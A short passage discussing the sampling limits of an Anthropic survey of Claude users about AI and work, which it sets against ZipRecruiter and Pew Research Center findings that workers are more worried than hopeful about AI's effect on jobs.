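The sample does not represent the workforce as a whole. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women. Anthropic included only Claude users with at least five recent sessions. The sample also missed many of the people with most to lose, such as graduates still looking for a first job. In a ZipRecruiter survey reported in WPSU's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), 47 per cent of recent graduates said AI had already affected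 hiring in their field.

Workers in general are gloomier than Claude users. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 employed American adults in October 2024 for *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use in the Workplace* (2025). It found that 52 per cent were worried about how AI would be used at work and 36 per cent were hopeful. In the long run, 32 per cent expected AI to leave them with fewer job opportunities and 6 per cent expected more. Only about one in six used AI for any of their work at the time, so most were judging something they had not used in their jobs.
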